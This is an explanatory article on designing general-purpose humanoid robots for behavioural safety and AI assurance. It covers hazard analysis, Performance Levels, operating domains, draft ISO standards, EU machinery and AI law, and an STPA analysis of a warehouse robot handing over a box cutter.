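# Behavioural safety and AI assurance as design requirements for general-purpose robots

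## What a general-purpose robot is and what has to be assured

A general-purpose robot is meant to perform many tasks in varied places, including tasks that its maker never programmed or listed. It usually takes instructions in ordinary language, and a trained model, called a learned policy, turns those instructions and the sensor data into movement. Few robots at work today fit this description. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million, mostly single-purpose units that spray car bodies or assemble the same circuit board repeatedly. Makers shipped roughly 2,500 humanoids in 2024, and a market forecast puts 2026 shipments near 82,000.

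The safety of a fenced industrial arm depends on a programmed path and a fence. An engineer wrote the path, so the arm repeats the same motion every cycle, and the fence keeps people out of its reach. If someone opens the gate, an interlock stops the arm. These safeguards depend little on how intelligent the arm is. A general-purpose robot in a shared space has neither a pre-written path nor a fence separating it from the people nearby.

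Some robots fall between the fenced arm and the general-purpose robot. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) describes collaborative robots, which work near people and must keep their force low enough that contact is unlikely to hurt. Humanoids are similar, but they can also tip over and land on somebody who was not touching them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) still defines machinery as linked parts joined for a specific application, which fits the fenced arm better than a machine that takes spoken requests.

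### How a learned policy produces actions

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) uses "generalist robot" to mean much the same as "general-purpose robot". It defines such a robot by its inputs, which are a task instruction and readings from several kinds of sensor, and its output, which is a change in the world.

The policy runs in a loop. Suppose the instruction is to bring the blue tote to the packing bench. The policy receives that instruction, the current camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, and computes a short sequence of target positions for the arms and legs. Conventional controllers convert the targets into motor currents. The robot moves a little, and the policy repeats the computation with new images, typically several times a second.

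Developers train the network in this loop on examples, mostly of experts completing a task successfully, instead of writing rules for it. They adjust its numerical weights until its outputs resemble the examples, so no line of code sets how near the gripper may pass to someone's face. That distance depends on the training data, the camera view and the wording of the instruction, and a change in any of them may shift it.

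Some designs split the work between a high-level planner, which produces steps that a person can read, and lower-level controllers, which carry them out. A vision-language-action model instead learns the whole mapping from images and words to movement, without a hand-designed boundary between planning and control. The split design looks easier to check because an engineer can inspect the plan, but Sinha and colleagues warn that mismatches in timing or representation between the two parts can cause unsafe behaviour that neither part would produce alone. The robot may also execute a sensible plan badly. In their example, a robot picks up a bag of chips as planned but crushes the chips.

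### An illustrative warehouse robot

The example used throughout is an invented robot with two legs, two arms and 30 actuators (powered joints). It stands 1.8 m tall, weighs 130 kg and walks at up to 1.5 m/s. It works 20 hours a day in a warehouse where staff walk past it, kneel beside it and sometimes talk to it. At first it moves totes (plastic carrying boxes), and later it assembles kits of parts.

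This robot weighs about twice as much as the average humanoid in the database that Prather and Keller cite, which is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg. Its weight matters more than its speed. At its top walking speed, it has about 146 joules of kinetic energy, but if it topples and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, the fall releases about 1,000 joules. Cutting the power, which makes most machines safe, could make this robot fall on somebody.

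When a robot switches from handling totes to handling kits, its hardware stays the same, including the brakes, joint limits and stop function, but more can go wrong. Unlike a tote, which is blunt and has handles, a kit may contain a blade or a bottle of solvent, and a colleague may ask the robot to pass either item over.

### Hazard, risk and the grading of safety functions

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a body that can fall or a gripper that can crush a finger. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. A safety function is a control function whose failure can immediately increase risk, a definition nearly identical to the one given by the safety company Pilz. Stopping when a person comes too close is a safety function, but placing a tote neatly on a shelf is not, even though a badly placed tote may fall on someone.

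Machine builders grade the reliability of a safety function by Performance Level (PL), from a to e. The scale comes from the standard EN ISO 13849-1, which IFA (2017), the German accident insurers' institute for occupational safety, explains in a guide. At PL d, the chance of a dangerous failure in any hour is between one in ten million and one in a million, and at PL e it is ten times lower. Another family of standards uses the Safety Integrity Level (SIL) instead. PL b and c correspond to SIL 1, PL d to SIL 2 and PL e to SIL 3, while PL a has no counterpart. The designer determines the level a function needs by asking whether the injury would be irreversible, whether people are in the danger zone often or for long, and whether they could get out of the way.

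At 20 hours a day, the robot runs about 7,300 hours a year. A stop function at the weak end of PL d would fail dangerously about once in 137 years of one robot's operation, so a fleet of 100 robots would have about 0.7 such failures a year. After such a failure, the stop would not work if someone needed it, but the failure does not necessarily lead to an injury.

Reliability figures for learned policies fall far short of that. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements. Over a 20-hour day, that is five an hour. Even if only one mistake in a thousand could injure anyone, the rate would be 0.005 an hour, or 5,000 times the upper limit of PL d. The comparison is rough because the 99% is hypothetical and a PL applies to safety functions, not to everything a robot does. But a gap of that size is a good reason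 not to make the policy responsible for the protective stop.

A safety case draws such evidence together into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano et al., 2023) gives the goal of a safety case for automated driving as showing an absence of unreasonable risk, so some risk can remain. A safety case also applies only to its stated use, so one for moving totes does not cover kits. *Assuring the safe deployment of AI-enabled robotics in industrial contexts* (Hawkins and McDermid, 2026) proposes that a single safety case should combine ethics, system-level safety engineering and AI assurance, so that no team can declare its own part safe in isolation.

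### Four failures of one robot

If a worn brake in a robot's shoulder fails to hold the arm when the power drops, the arm can fall on someone's hand. This is a problem of functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective control functions working correctly, including when components fail. The well-known remedies are a second brake, a regular self-test, and parts with a documented failure rate, and the performance level (PL) calculation is meant for such cases.

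Behavioural safety concerns whether a robot's chosen actions are safe in context, even when nothing has broken. For example, a worker asks a robot for a box cutter, and the robot holds it out blade first, at a permitted speed and well within its force limit. Every component performs to specification, but the worker closes a hand on the blade. A better stop function would not have helped, because nothing happened that should have triggered it. Sinha and colleagues describe a slower hazard, in which a robot leaves a blanket on a space heater and the geometry of the scene is dangerous only because of what a heater does.

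Next, a worker kneels behind a pallet to read a label. The robot's person detector, a neural network that looks for people in camera images, was trained mostly on images of people standing or walking. It fails to detect the worker, and the robot walks on. AI assurance means justified confidence, backed by evidence, that learned components meet their requirements under stated conditions, and here nobody had that evidence for kneeling people. The failure can be classified as a systematic fault, which IFA describes as built into a system since its design, like a software error. But engineers usually address software errors by checking the code against a specification, and nobody can specify a kneeling person in pixels. The evidence has to come from data showing how many kneeling people the test images contained, in what light, how many the detector missed, and how closely the images resemble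 this warehouse. If the detector also triggers the protective stop, the stop won't activate when the detector misses someone, however reliable its electronics are.

The last failure affects one robot out of several hundred. A technician on the production line sets the wrong zero on its wrist force sensor, so the robot presses harder than its readings show and bruises a worker during a handover that every other unit performs gently. The design and the prototype tests were sound, but this unit does not match the assessed design. Quality engineering covers the methods that make every unit and every software release conform to that design.

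Real accidents will not always be so easy to classify. If the robot offered the blade because its vision model mistook it for the handle, the gap is in AI assurance. If the model recognised the blade and the policy held it out anyway, the gap is behavioural, possibly because nobody wrote a requirement that the robot offer tools handle first. Without that requirement, AI assurance has nothing to check against, so a project that leaves out the behavioural work can produce a great deal of evidence about the wrong things.

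### "Behavioural safety" as a term

"Behavioural safety" has no settled definition in robotics, unlike functional safety, which has decades of standards behind it. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots that run on learned models, calls it the "most recent and least codified" of three paradigms. Functional safety came first, with industrial robots, and deals with component failures. Physical safety followed, with collaborative robots, and limits force and pressure. Behavioural safety deals with hazards that come from the robot's own decisions in an open world that it observes only in part. Feng and colleagues insist that each paradigm adds to the earlier ones, so a robot that makes good decisions still needs interlocks and gentle contact.

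They trace the concern to automated driving, where the term "behavioural safety" was in use by 2017. *On the Road to Fully Self-Driving* (2017), the self-driving car company Waymo's first safety report, lists behavioural safety beside functional, crash, operational and non-collision safety, and defines it as the driving decisions and behaviour of the vehicles on the road. Functional safety means operating safely despite a fault, so the cars carry a second computer and backup steering and braking. Waymo (2020) kept the five areas and the definition. A month later, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) grouped the company's methods under hardware, the behaviour of the driving system, and vehicle operations.

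The idea only partly transfers to robots. Waymo could start from traffic rules, which already define much of good driving for humans. No comparable rules exist for tasks such as handing someone a knife, so a robot maker has to write most of the standard for good behaviour before it can measure a robot against it.

Usage within robotics also varies. Feng and colleagues include deliberate attacks such as jailbreaks, which are inputs crafted to get round a model's restrictions. The *POSITRON Whitepaper*, a vendor's document on humanoids, applies "AI Behavioral Safety" to the tier of a product architecture in which large models analyse the scene. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) lists threatening remarks and discriminatory treatment, as well as collisions, among the risks of AI robots. Sinha and colleagues prefer "embodied AI safety" for the whole field. It is therefore worth asking what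 the phrase covers when it appears in a supplier's brochure.

Occupational safety specialists use a similar term, "behaviour-based safety", for changing how workers behave. Supervisors observe workers and give them feedback on habits such as lifting with a bent back or not wearing gloves. A manufacturer that responds to the box-cutter accident by teaching staff to keep their hands back is practising behaviour-based safety and has not changed the robot.

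Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found that most focused on physical safety.

### Why safety cannot wait for capability

Sinha and colleagues call it a common misconception that a robot can be made capable first and safe afterwards. They argue, roughly, that each stage of development limits what later stages can achieve. The training data influence what the policy can represent and predict. The hardware limits every software safeguard, because software cannot respond to a hazard that the sensors do not pick up. For example, a robot with no sense of smell cannot detect spoiled milk before serving it. The remaining option at the end is a guardrail around the finished policy, which for a robot that does many things may need an understanding of danger as broad as the robot's repertoire. They treat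 building such a guardrail as an open problem.

The paper argues by example and does not compare robots whose makers started early with robots whose makers started late. It also does not support the strongest version of the claim, that nothing useful can be done later. Sinha and colleagues note that language models acquire much of their safety in post-training, the specialised training that follows the first broad round. The weaker claim that safety depends on some early decisions that are very hard to reverse seems right, and it is enough for a designer.

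Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the company's own account of its humanoid Digit, describes safety improving after a working robot existed, with much of the improvement requiring new hardware. By the third generation, Digit had only a remote emergency stop for functional safety. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but found that the robot fell over when communication with the controller failed, which created risks they had not accounted for. Later they put a dedicated safety computer on board to intervene when the main control system had a bug or produced a bad decision, and added a stop that brings the robot to rest before cutting power. Even then, every Digit in the field worked behind barriers. The company was aiming for its fifth generation to share space with people, at a distance.

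For the warehouse robot, the choice of sensors is probably the decision that seems easiest to postpone. A tote held at chest height hides the floor just ahead, where the kneeling worker is. A camera at hip height might solve that, but adding one after launch means rewiring and recalibrating the robot, collecting new data because the detector and the policy learned from the old views, and then repeating the tests.

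Mass is even harder to change. Long shifts require big batteries, strong joints require heavy gearboxes, and by the time the robot weighs 130 kg, its whole structure is designed around that weight. Software can halve the robot's speed, which cuts its kinetic energy to about 37 joules, but no software setting reduces the 1,000 joules of the fall.

The frame needs space for independent computing hardware from the start of the design. A protective stop should have its own processor, power supply and route to the motor drives, so that it still works if the main computer crashes. On a legged robot, the stop must also be able to bring the machine down gently, so it has to work with the balance control. Digit's external controller shows the risk of making a stop only partly independent, because its reliance on a communication link created a new hazard.

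Training data may be the least visible of these commitments. Developers often start from a model that someone else trained on internet material, which they cannot fully inspect, and then add demonstrations that mostly show tasks going well. They can record the missing cases later, but Sinha and colleagues observe that collecting examples of dangerous situations may endanger people. If a team spends two years recording only tote-moving, it will have thousands of hours of successful lifts when the kits arrive, but perhaps no recording of a colleague reaching into the robot's grip.

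## Defining the permitted uses and the rules that apply

Nobody can judge whether two years of tote-moving recordings are enough until the robot's intended uses are written down. Machinery risk assessment starts with this step, which ISO 12100, the general international standard on the subject, calls determining the limits of the machinery. The next steps are identifying hazards, estimating and evaluating the risks, and reducing them. The European Union's Machinery Regulation lists the same steps in the same order and makes determining the limits a legal duty of the manufacturer.

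ISO 12100 sorts the limits into four groups. Use limits cover what the machine does, in which operating modes, who operates it and who else may be nearby. Space limits cover its reach and the room people need around it, and time limits cover how long the machine and its wearing parts last. The last group covers everything else, such as the materials the machine handles and the dust and temperatures it has to tolerate. An engineer could define all these limits for a bench drill in an afternoon. Most of them are manageable for the warehouse robot too, because the maker knows its reach, its weight and its 7,300 working hours a year. The use limits are the hardest to define because the robot is sold as a machine with no fixed use.

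### Why nobody can assess "any task"

If the maker enters "any task the user asks for" as the permitted use, the designer has no specific task on which to base the risk assessment. In a handover, the severity of an injury depends on what the robot is holding, and its probability depends on how close people come and how often the policy gets that task wrong. The Performance Level (PL) a safety function needs also depends on the task, so the designer can only assume the worst case, which leads to PL e for every safety function. Even that does nothing about the hazard from a bottle of solvent, because a very reliable stop function receives no information about what the bottle contains.

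Testing has the same problem. Suppose the robot handles 12 kinds of tote in 5 tasks, on 4 kinds of floor, with people nearby in 6 typical positions, which makes 1,440 combinations. Ten trials of each, at three minutes a trial, take 720 hours, or 36 of the robot's 20-hour days. If kits add 200 different parts to the items it handles, the same tests take 636 days. Real test programmes only test a sample, but they have to draw it from a defined population, which a permitted use of "any task" does not give them.

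European law classes a machine that cannot yet perform a specific application by itself as partly completed machinery. The European Union explains "specific application" as the well-defined operations the product is designed for. Makers of industrial arms often use this category, selling the arm with assembly instructions, and the company that builds it into a working cell takes on the manufacturer's duties for the whole cell. The maker of a general-purpose robot might do the same and leave the application to the customer. That could work where the customer employs safety engineers, but it looks doubtful where a shift leader just tells the robot what to do, because each spoken request would amount to designing a new application.

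### An operating domain for the warehouse robot

An operating domain is the set of stated places, people, objects, tasks and conditions for which someone has assessed the robot. Developers of automated cars use the similar term "operational design domain". Such a domain might limit a car to certain streets in dry weather. A first version for the warehouse robot could look like this, with invented figures.

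| | First release covers | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Two mapped halls with dry, level floors and aisles at least 2 m wide | Loading dock, stairs, freezer hall |
| People | Trained staff who walk, stand, crouch or kneel nearby | Visitors and the public |
| Objects | Closed totes up to 15 kg | Open totes, loose parts, blades, chemicals |
| Tasks | Fetching, carrying and stacking up to chest height | Handovers, assembly, lifting anything over a person |
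| Instructions | Orders from the warehouse software; "stop", "wait" and "move back" from anyone | All other spoken requests |
| Supervision | A trained supervisor on site who can reach the robot within two minutes | Unstaffed hours, remote driving |
| Foreseeable misuse | Requests for tools, overfilled totes, leaning on the robot, stepping over floor markings | Misuse that nobody could readily predict |

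Each entry has to be something that a person or a sensor can check, such as "at least 150 lux at floor level" rather than "good lighting". Each boundary also needs something or someone to enforce it, because a boundary that is only written in the manual will probably be broken during a busy shift. A map can keep the robot out of the loading dock, a force sensor can reject a 20 kg tote, and the site manager can keep visitors out of the hall.

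Staff kneel to read labels on low pallets, and the person detector misses them when they do. The easiest fix, and a common temptation, is to declare kneeling outside the domain in the entry for people. But staff would go on kneeling, so the safety case would be correct on paper while the robot still missed workers in the aisle. The maker can instead improve the detector, or the site can move the labels to waist height.

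The assessment should cover misuse as well as permitted uses. The European Union defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the instructions do not intend but that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". For example, a worker might predictably ask a robot with two hands to pass the box cutter. Under the Regulation, the manufacturer must first remove the hazard by design or minimise it, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about what remains. A gripper that fits tote handles but cannot hold a thin object would be a design remedy, a check that makes the robot decline the request would be a protective measure, and an instruction not to ask the robot for tools would be a warning.

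Where the circumstances and risks call for it, the Regulation requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazardous situation. For a robot that listens to speech, this plausibly includes attempts to talk it into doing something the maker excluded.

Spoken instructions are the hardest entry to limit, because people can phrase the same request in many ways. A maker can allow any wording and still restrict the robot to a fixed list of tasks. A language model may accept "grab that blue thing for packing" as well as a formal order, so long as the result is always one of the permitted tasks or a refusal. The assessment then has to cover whether the robot performs each listed task safely and how often it maps a request to the wrong one.

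### A narrow domain or general constraints

The domain above excludes most of what the buyer may have hoped for. The alternative is a broad domain with constraints that apply to every task: a speed limit near people, a force limit, a ban on holding loads above anyone's head, and a ban on handing over dangerous objects. With this approach, the maker doesn't need a new assessment for each job. It also suits a policy that can already do tasks nobody listed.

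These constraints differ, though, in how much the robot must understand to follow them. It can keep to a speed or force limit by measuring its own joints and its distance to the nearest person, and the limit means the same in a hospital as in a warehouse. To follow the rule "Do not hand over dangerous objects", the robot must first recognise which objects are dangerous, and a bottle of water and a bottle of solvent may differ only in the label. This kind of constraint works only as well as the robot understands each new setting, so it needs fresh evidence every time the setting changes. Sinha and colleagues raised this difficulty about guardrails that must detect danger across the full range of the robot's actions.

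Limiting a robot to a narrow domain on paper does not remove its other abilities. If its policy has learned to pick up a knife, the robot can still do so after the maker writes "totes only" in a document. Unless something outside the policy blocks other tasks, the robot may perform tasks the maker never tested.

It is probably best to apply the physical constraints everywhere and also restrict the robot to a closed list of tasks, which the maker extends as evidence comes in. European law tends towards the same approach. If a machine has what the European Union calls fully or partially self-evolving behaviour, its control system must not cause actions "beyond its defined task and movement space". A maker that cannot define the task will struggle to show compliance.

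The European Union expects the first assessment to cover software updates and developments that the maker already foresees when the product goes on sale. If the maker plans to permit kit assembly later, the first assessment should cover its hazards, even while the function stays locked. A customer who makes a change the maker did not foresee may take on the maker's duties. This happens if the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the remedy requires either guards or protective devices that alter the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. The law calls this a substantial modification, and a purely digital change can qualify.

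### Which safety standards cover the robot

Some standards, such as ISO 12100, apply to machines in general, while type C standards each cover one kind of machine. The type C standards for robots divide mainly by where the robot works and how it moves, so the operating domain largely determines which one applies.

The main standard for factories is ISO 10218:2025. Part 1 covers the industrial robot itself and Part 2 its integration into an application. The 2025 edition added the limits on contact force and pressure for collaborative robots, which ISO had previously published separately. The standard suits an arm bolted to the floor. In its proposal for a new standard on balancing robots, ISO pointed out that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that have to balance actively, and that ISO 13482 does not address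 industrial settings. None of the three therefore fully covered the warehouse robot, which walks, balances and works in industry. ISO also excludes balancing robots from ISO/WD 26058-1, a separate working draft for industrial mobile robots.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The number of legs, wheels or arms does not matter. An industrial environment is a workplace where public access is restricted or not allowed. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 will cover integrating it into applications.

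Several of the draft's exclusions affect the domain table. The draft does not cover hazards from severe conditions such as freezer work, so adding the freezer hall would take the robot outside its scope. It excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control, so a remote-driving mode for freeing a stuck robot would need some thought. It also excludes hazards from loads that can be dangerous by nature, such as acids and molten metal. Totes are within scope, but a kit containing a bottle of solvent might not be.

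In June 2026 ISO 25785-1 was a committee draft, the stage at which the committee begins to consult on the text. Novanta, a components supplier in the working group, describes in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* a three-year schedule that started in July 2025, which puts publication around mid-2028. Europe plans to adopt the text, and DIN, the German standards body, lists the project as *prEN ISO 25785-1*. Until the standard is published, a supplier that claims to comply with it can only be complying with a draft that may still change. Makers meanwhile have to work from ISO 12100, use the parts of ISO 10218 that fit, and justify their other safety decisions themselves, above all how they handle the risk of falling.

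If the same robot starts working among customers, it falls outside the scope of ISO 25785-1, and the revision of ISO 13482 becomes the closest matching standard. The revision covers service robots in personal, professional and commercial applications, includes conditions for physical contact between people and robots, and excludes industrial and medical uses. In June 2026 it was a final draft entering formal approval, and it will replace the 2014 edition. ISO/IEC TR 5469 and TS 22440 address how to justify using AI in safety functions, not which uses to permit.

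Standards are voluntary, but if the European Union has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, a product that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Without such a standard, the maker has to show in its own technical file that the product complies.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Robots already placed on the market under the old directive may stay on sale.

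Some general requirements of the EU's Machinery Regulation are hard for a two-legged robot to meet. Machinery must be stable enough not to overturn or fall, and an interrupted power supply must not lead to a hazardous situation. A 130 kg biped that collapses when its battery fails creates the kind of hazard these requirements are meant to prevent. If the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the Regulation requires the manufacturer to come as close to it as possible. ISO 25785-1 should eventually settle questions such as how close a humanoid that can fall has to come.

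Two lists in Annex I of the Regulation, Part A and Part B, determine how a machine must be assessed. If a machine is on neither list, its maker assesses it. The maker may also assess a Part B product alone, such as a separately sold device that detects people, but only by following harmonised standards or EU common specifications that cover all the relevant requirements. For a Part A product, an independent notified body must take part, whatever standards the maker followed. The notified body either examines a specimen of the type, approves and monitors the maker's full quality system, or verifies each unit.

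Part A includes safety components that use machine learning to ensure a safety function and that the European Union regards as wholly or partly "self-evolving". It also includes machines with such systems built in. Humanoids as such appear on neither list. In *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), the coordination group of Europe's machinery notified bodies advises that the third party assesses only the embedded system rather than the whole machine.

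Suppose a conventional laser scanner triggers the warehouse robot's protective stop. No learned component ensures a safety function, so the maker may assess the entire robot itself, even though a learned policy directs nearly every movement. If the maker replaces the scanner with its own learned person detector, a notified body has to assess the detector and the system around it. If the maker buys a detector that a third party has already assessed, using that detector does not by itself require another third-party assessment of the robot.

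The strictest procedure therefore applies to the component that protects people, not to the policy that may endanger them. This gives makers a reason to keep machine learning out of the protective stop, which is good engineering anyway. But the maker alone would assess the risk of the box-cutter accident described in the first section. Learned runtime monitors, which check a robot's situation or proposed actions and can override them, are harder to classify. If the maker's risk assessment relies on a learned monitor to block blades, the monitor seems to perform a safety function and therefore to need third-party assessment.

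Lawyers and certifiers also disagree about what "self-evolving" means. Nearly all robot models learn during development and then run with fixed weights. The European Union explains in a recital that third-party assessment should not extend to software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A neural network with fixed weights arguably fits the first half of that description but not the second, since nobody programmed it in the ordinary sense. Intertek (2025), a certification company, favours a reading based on capability, under which a system trained before sale can still count as self-evolving. Intertek sells assessments, so it has an interest in the wider reading. But the Union's own reasons for singling out these systems include opacity and dependence on data, and both apply to a network with fixed weights.

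Official guidance had not resolved this by the autumn of 2026. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a vendor's running account of the work, the Commission's experts endorsed four chapters on subjects such as cybersecurity and vibration on 5 November. The draft on AI-based safety functions still lacked full approval in the editorial group. A maker that plans to ship a learned detector in early 2027 would be prudent to approach a notified body now, because the narrower reading could prove wrong after the robots are on site.

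### What the AI Act still does

The EU's AI Act originally placed a second set of duties on high-risk AI in machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A, but for those in Section B, the AI Act mostly classifies the system and leaves the requirements to the product law.

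The Commission must now add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's provisions on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards on AI exist, manufacturers may rely on the harmonised standards written for the AI Act. In a sheet that predates this change, the notified bodies tell their members to check machinery against the AI Act's own requirements, but the Omnibus has replaced that arrangement.

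EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* identifies a practical gain for makers, who in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, published by Social Europe, calls the move concerning because AI increasingly performs functions that once belonged to mechanical safeguards. The move itself causes no delay, since the AI Act's duties for AI in other regulated products also start on 2 August 2028. The critics have more reason to worry about what the new requirements will contain. The Omnibus requires a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, but workers will get it only if the Commission writes the requirements well and on time. From January 2027 until those requirements apply, a learned safety component faces third-party assessment against rules that contain little specific to machine learning.

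The two acts also differ in what they treat as safety-related. Under the amended AI Act, a part is a safety component if it is meant to prevent or mitigate risk, or if its failure or malfunction endangers people. A learned policy that moves the arms of a 130 kg robot seems to meet the second test, although a recital excludes systems that serve only automation or convenience. To be high-risk, the system must also belong to a product that needs third-party assessment, so a learned policy in a robot that detects people with a laser scanner is probably not high-risk. Adding a learned person detector would make the detector high-risk and, on a literal reading, perhaps the policy as well.

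### The United States and China

The United States does not generally require industrial robots to be assessed before sale, as the EU does. Employers must by law keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards, and voluntary standards help to show what that involves. The main standard for robots is ANSI/A3 R15.06, published by the Association for Advancing Automation (A3). Its 2025 edition adopts ISO 10218:2025, so it has the same gap for walking robots. A3 addresses robots that balance actively in a technical report, TR R15.108. The report is guidance, so a buyer who wants its recommendations to bind the supplier has to write them into the contract.

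China has begun with a framework for organising standards. At the end of February 2026, the standardisation committee for humanoid robots and embodied intelligence, which works under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, released a six-part standards system covering common foundations, computing, limbs and components, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics. The framework is not a test that a robot can pass, so a supplier that cites it should also name the individual standard it followed.

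### The same robot in a warehouse, a shop and a home

Moving the robot to a different setting changes most of the assessment, even though the hardware stays the same. In a shop, a child may run out from behind a shelf, below the height where the cameras usually detect faces. In a home, there may be no supervisor, and the objects are whatever the household owns. The European Union requires manufacturers to take into account that consumers lack a professional's knowledge and experience, including when a business uses the machine to serve them.

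The requirement for third-party assessment depends on whether a learned system ensures a safety function, not on this rise in exposure. A warehouse robot with a learned detector therefore needs a notified body, while a home robot with a conventional scanner may not, even if it works near a toddler.

Home robots may also fall outside the Machinery Regulation, which excludes household appliances for domestic use that are covered by the EU's electrical or radio equipment laws, such as a washing machine with Wi-Fi. It is debatable whether a walking robot that does laundry is a household appliance. If it is, the Machinery Regulation does not apply to it. The AI Act's high-risk duties could then apply directly if the robot also needed third-party assessment, because radio equipment remains in Section A of the Act's Annex I.

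| | Warehouse | Shop | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| People nearby | Trained staff | Customers of any age, staff | Residents, guests, small children |
| Objects | Closed totes, later kits | Goods on open shelves, customers' bags | Anything in the household |
| Supervision | Trained supervisor on site | Staff with other work to do | Often nobody |
| Closest ISO standard | ISO 25785-1, in draft | ISO 13482 revision, commercial use | ISO 13482 revision, personal use |
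| EU product law | Machinery Regulation | Machinery Regulation | Machinery Regulation, unless the robot counts as a household appliance |
| Learned detector that triggers the stop | Third party, if "self-evolving" covers it | Same | Same, if the Machinery Regulation applies |
| What the maker has to assess afresh | First assessment | Children, crowds, requests from strangers | Stairs, pets, unknown objects, hours without supervision |

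## Finding hazards and writing behavioural requirements

Once the maker has written down what the robot is for, the maker can look for what might go wrong in each use. Engineers often start with failure mode and effects analysis, in which they list every component, the ways it can fail and the consequences. On the warehouse robot, this quickly finds the worn shoulder brake. It misses the box-cutter accident, because every component was working when the robot held the tool out blade first. An analyst could add a row for "policy gives wrong output", but that row would cover both a crooked tote and a stabbing, and would be too broad to help the analyst find a remedy for either.

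*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar accident in a home. Someone asks a robot to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm follows a path that touches nothing, the cord tightens, and the pitcher slides off the table. The robot may have recognised both objects, and its collision check was correct. But the check covered only the distance between the arm and the pitcher, while the owner wanted the pitcher to stay intact.

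Tsai and colleagues list six things that must stay connected: the task, the intended safety requirement, the rule or learned behaviour that represents it, the evidence the robot has, the action it takes, and the physical outcome. Harm can arise at any of these connections, even when the parts on both sides work.

### One handover, analysed with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control, with broken parts as only one possible cause. Analysts first name the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that lead to them. Then they diagram who controls what, ask how each command could be unsafe, and look for reasons the robot might give such a command.

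For example, a worker might ask the warehouse robot for a box cutter. The analysis has to cover this foreseeable misuse even though handovers are outside the first operating domain.

The losses are an injured person, damaged goods or equipment, and a robot that no longer does useful work. The analysis includes the last because otherwise a robot that refuses every request would count as a perfect design.

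In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss if conditions are unfavourable. Three matter here:

- H1: an exposed blade is within a person's reach while the robot holds or moves it.
- H2: the robot lets go of the cutter when nobody has hold of it.
- H3: a person pulls on the robot hard enough to upset its balance.

The control structure starts with the worker, who sends a request to a planner. The planner selects a task, the learned policy computes targets for the arm and gripper, and joint controllers drive the motors. A separate safety controller can stop the motion. Camera images, joint positions and the force at the wrist flow back to the policy. Drawing this structure reveals two gaps. Only the cameras can show whether the blade is out, and the gripper's fingers may block their view. The safety controller receives distances and speeds, but no information about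 what the gripper is holding.

The analyst then asks STPA's four standard questions about each command. The answers for "hand over the cutter", which includes extending the arm and opening the gripper, might look like this.

| How the command could be unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The robot does not give it | The robot stands still with the cutter in its hand, and the impatient worker reaches in to take it | H1 |
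| The robot gives it | The blade is out and points at the worker | H1 |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The arm extends before the worker has turned round, or the gripper opens before the worker's hand has closed | H1, H2 |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | A protective stop freezes the arm with the blade sticking out into the aisle, or the gripper holds on while the worker pulls | H1, H3 |

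A list of component failures would probably include none of these. In the last row, the protective stop works as designed but leaves a knife at waist height in a walkway.

The final step looks for causes. Take the case where the robot holds out the cutter with the blade exposed:

- The blade and handle are both grey, and the policy treats the cutter as closed.
- The policy learned handovers from recordings of mugs and tape rolls, which people can take from any side.
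- The planner asks for the handle to face the worker, but the lower-level controller accepts only a position, so the orientation gets lost between them.
- The blade was retracted when the robot picked the cutter up, and the grip pushed the slider forward.

Each cause needs a different remedy. More training images would help with the first but not the fourth, which requires a different gripper or a ban on that type of cutter.

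A learned policy makes this step harder. Analysts normally ask what the controller took to be true. In conventional software they can read that from a variable, but in a neural network it is spread over millions of weights, so the scenarios above are guesses that someone has to test. Tsai and colleagues suggest a good way to do this, which is to run the same scene twice and change only the fact that matters. Their two runs differ in whether the cord can pull the pitcher. The warehouse team could present the same cutter in the same place, once with the blade in and once with it out. If the robot behaves identically, the policy is probably not using the blade's position.

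### Using a hazard taxonomy to look for gaps

Analysts using STPA find only what they think to ask about, so a list drawn up by someone else is a useful check. Sinha and colleagues divide the risks of generalist robots into contextual hazards, misalignment and adversarial actors.

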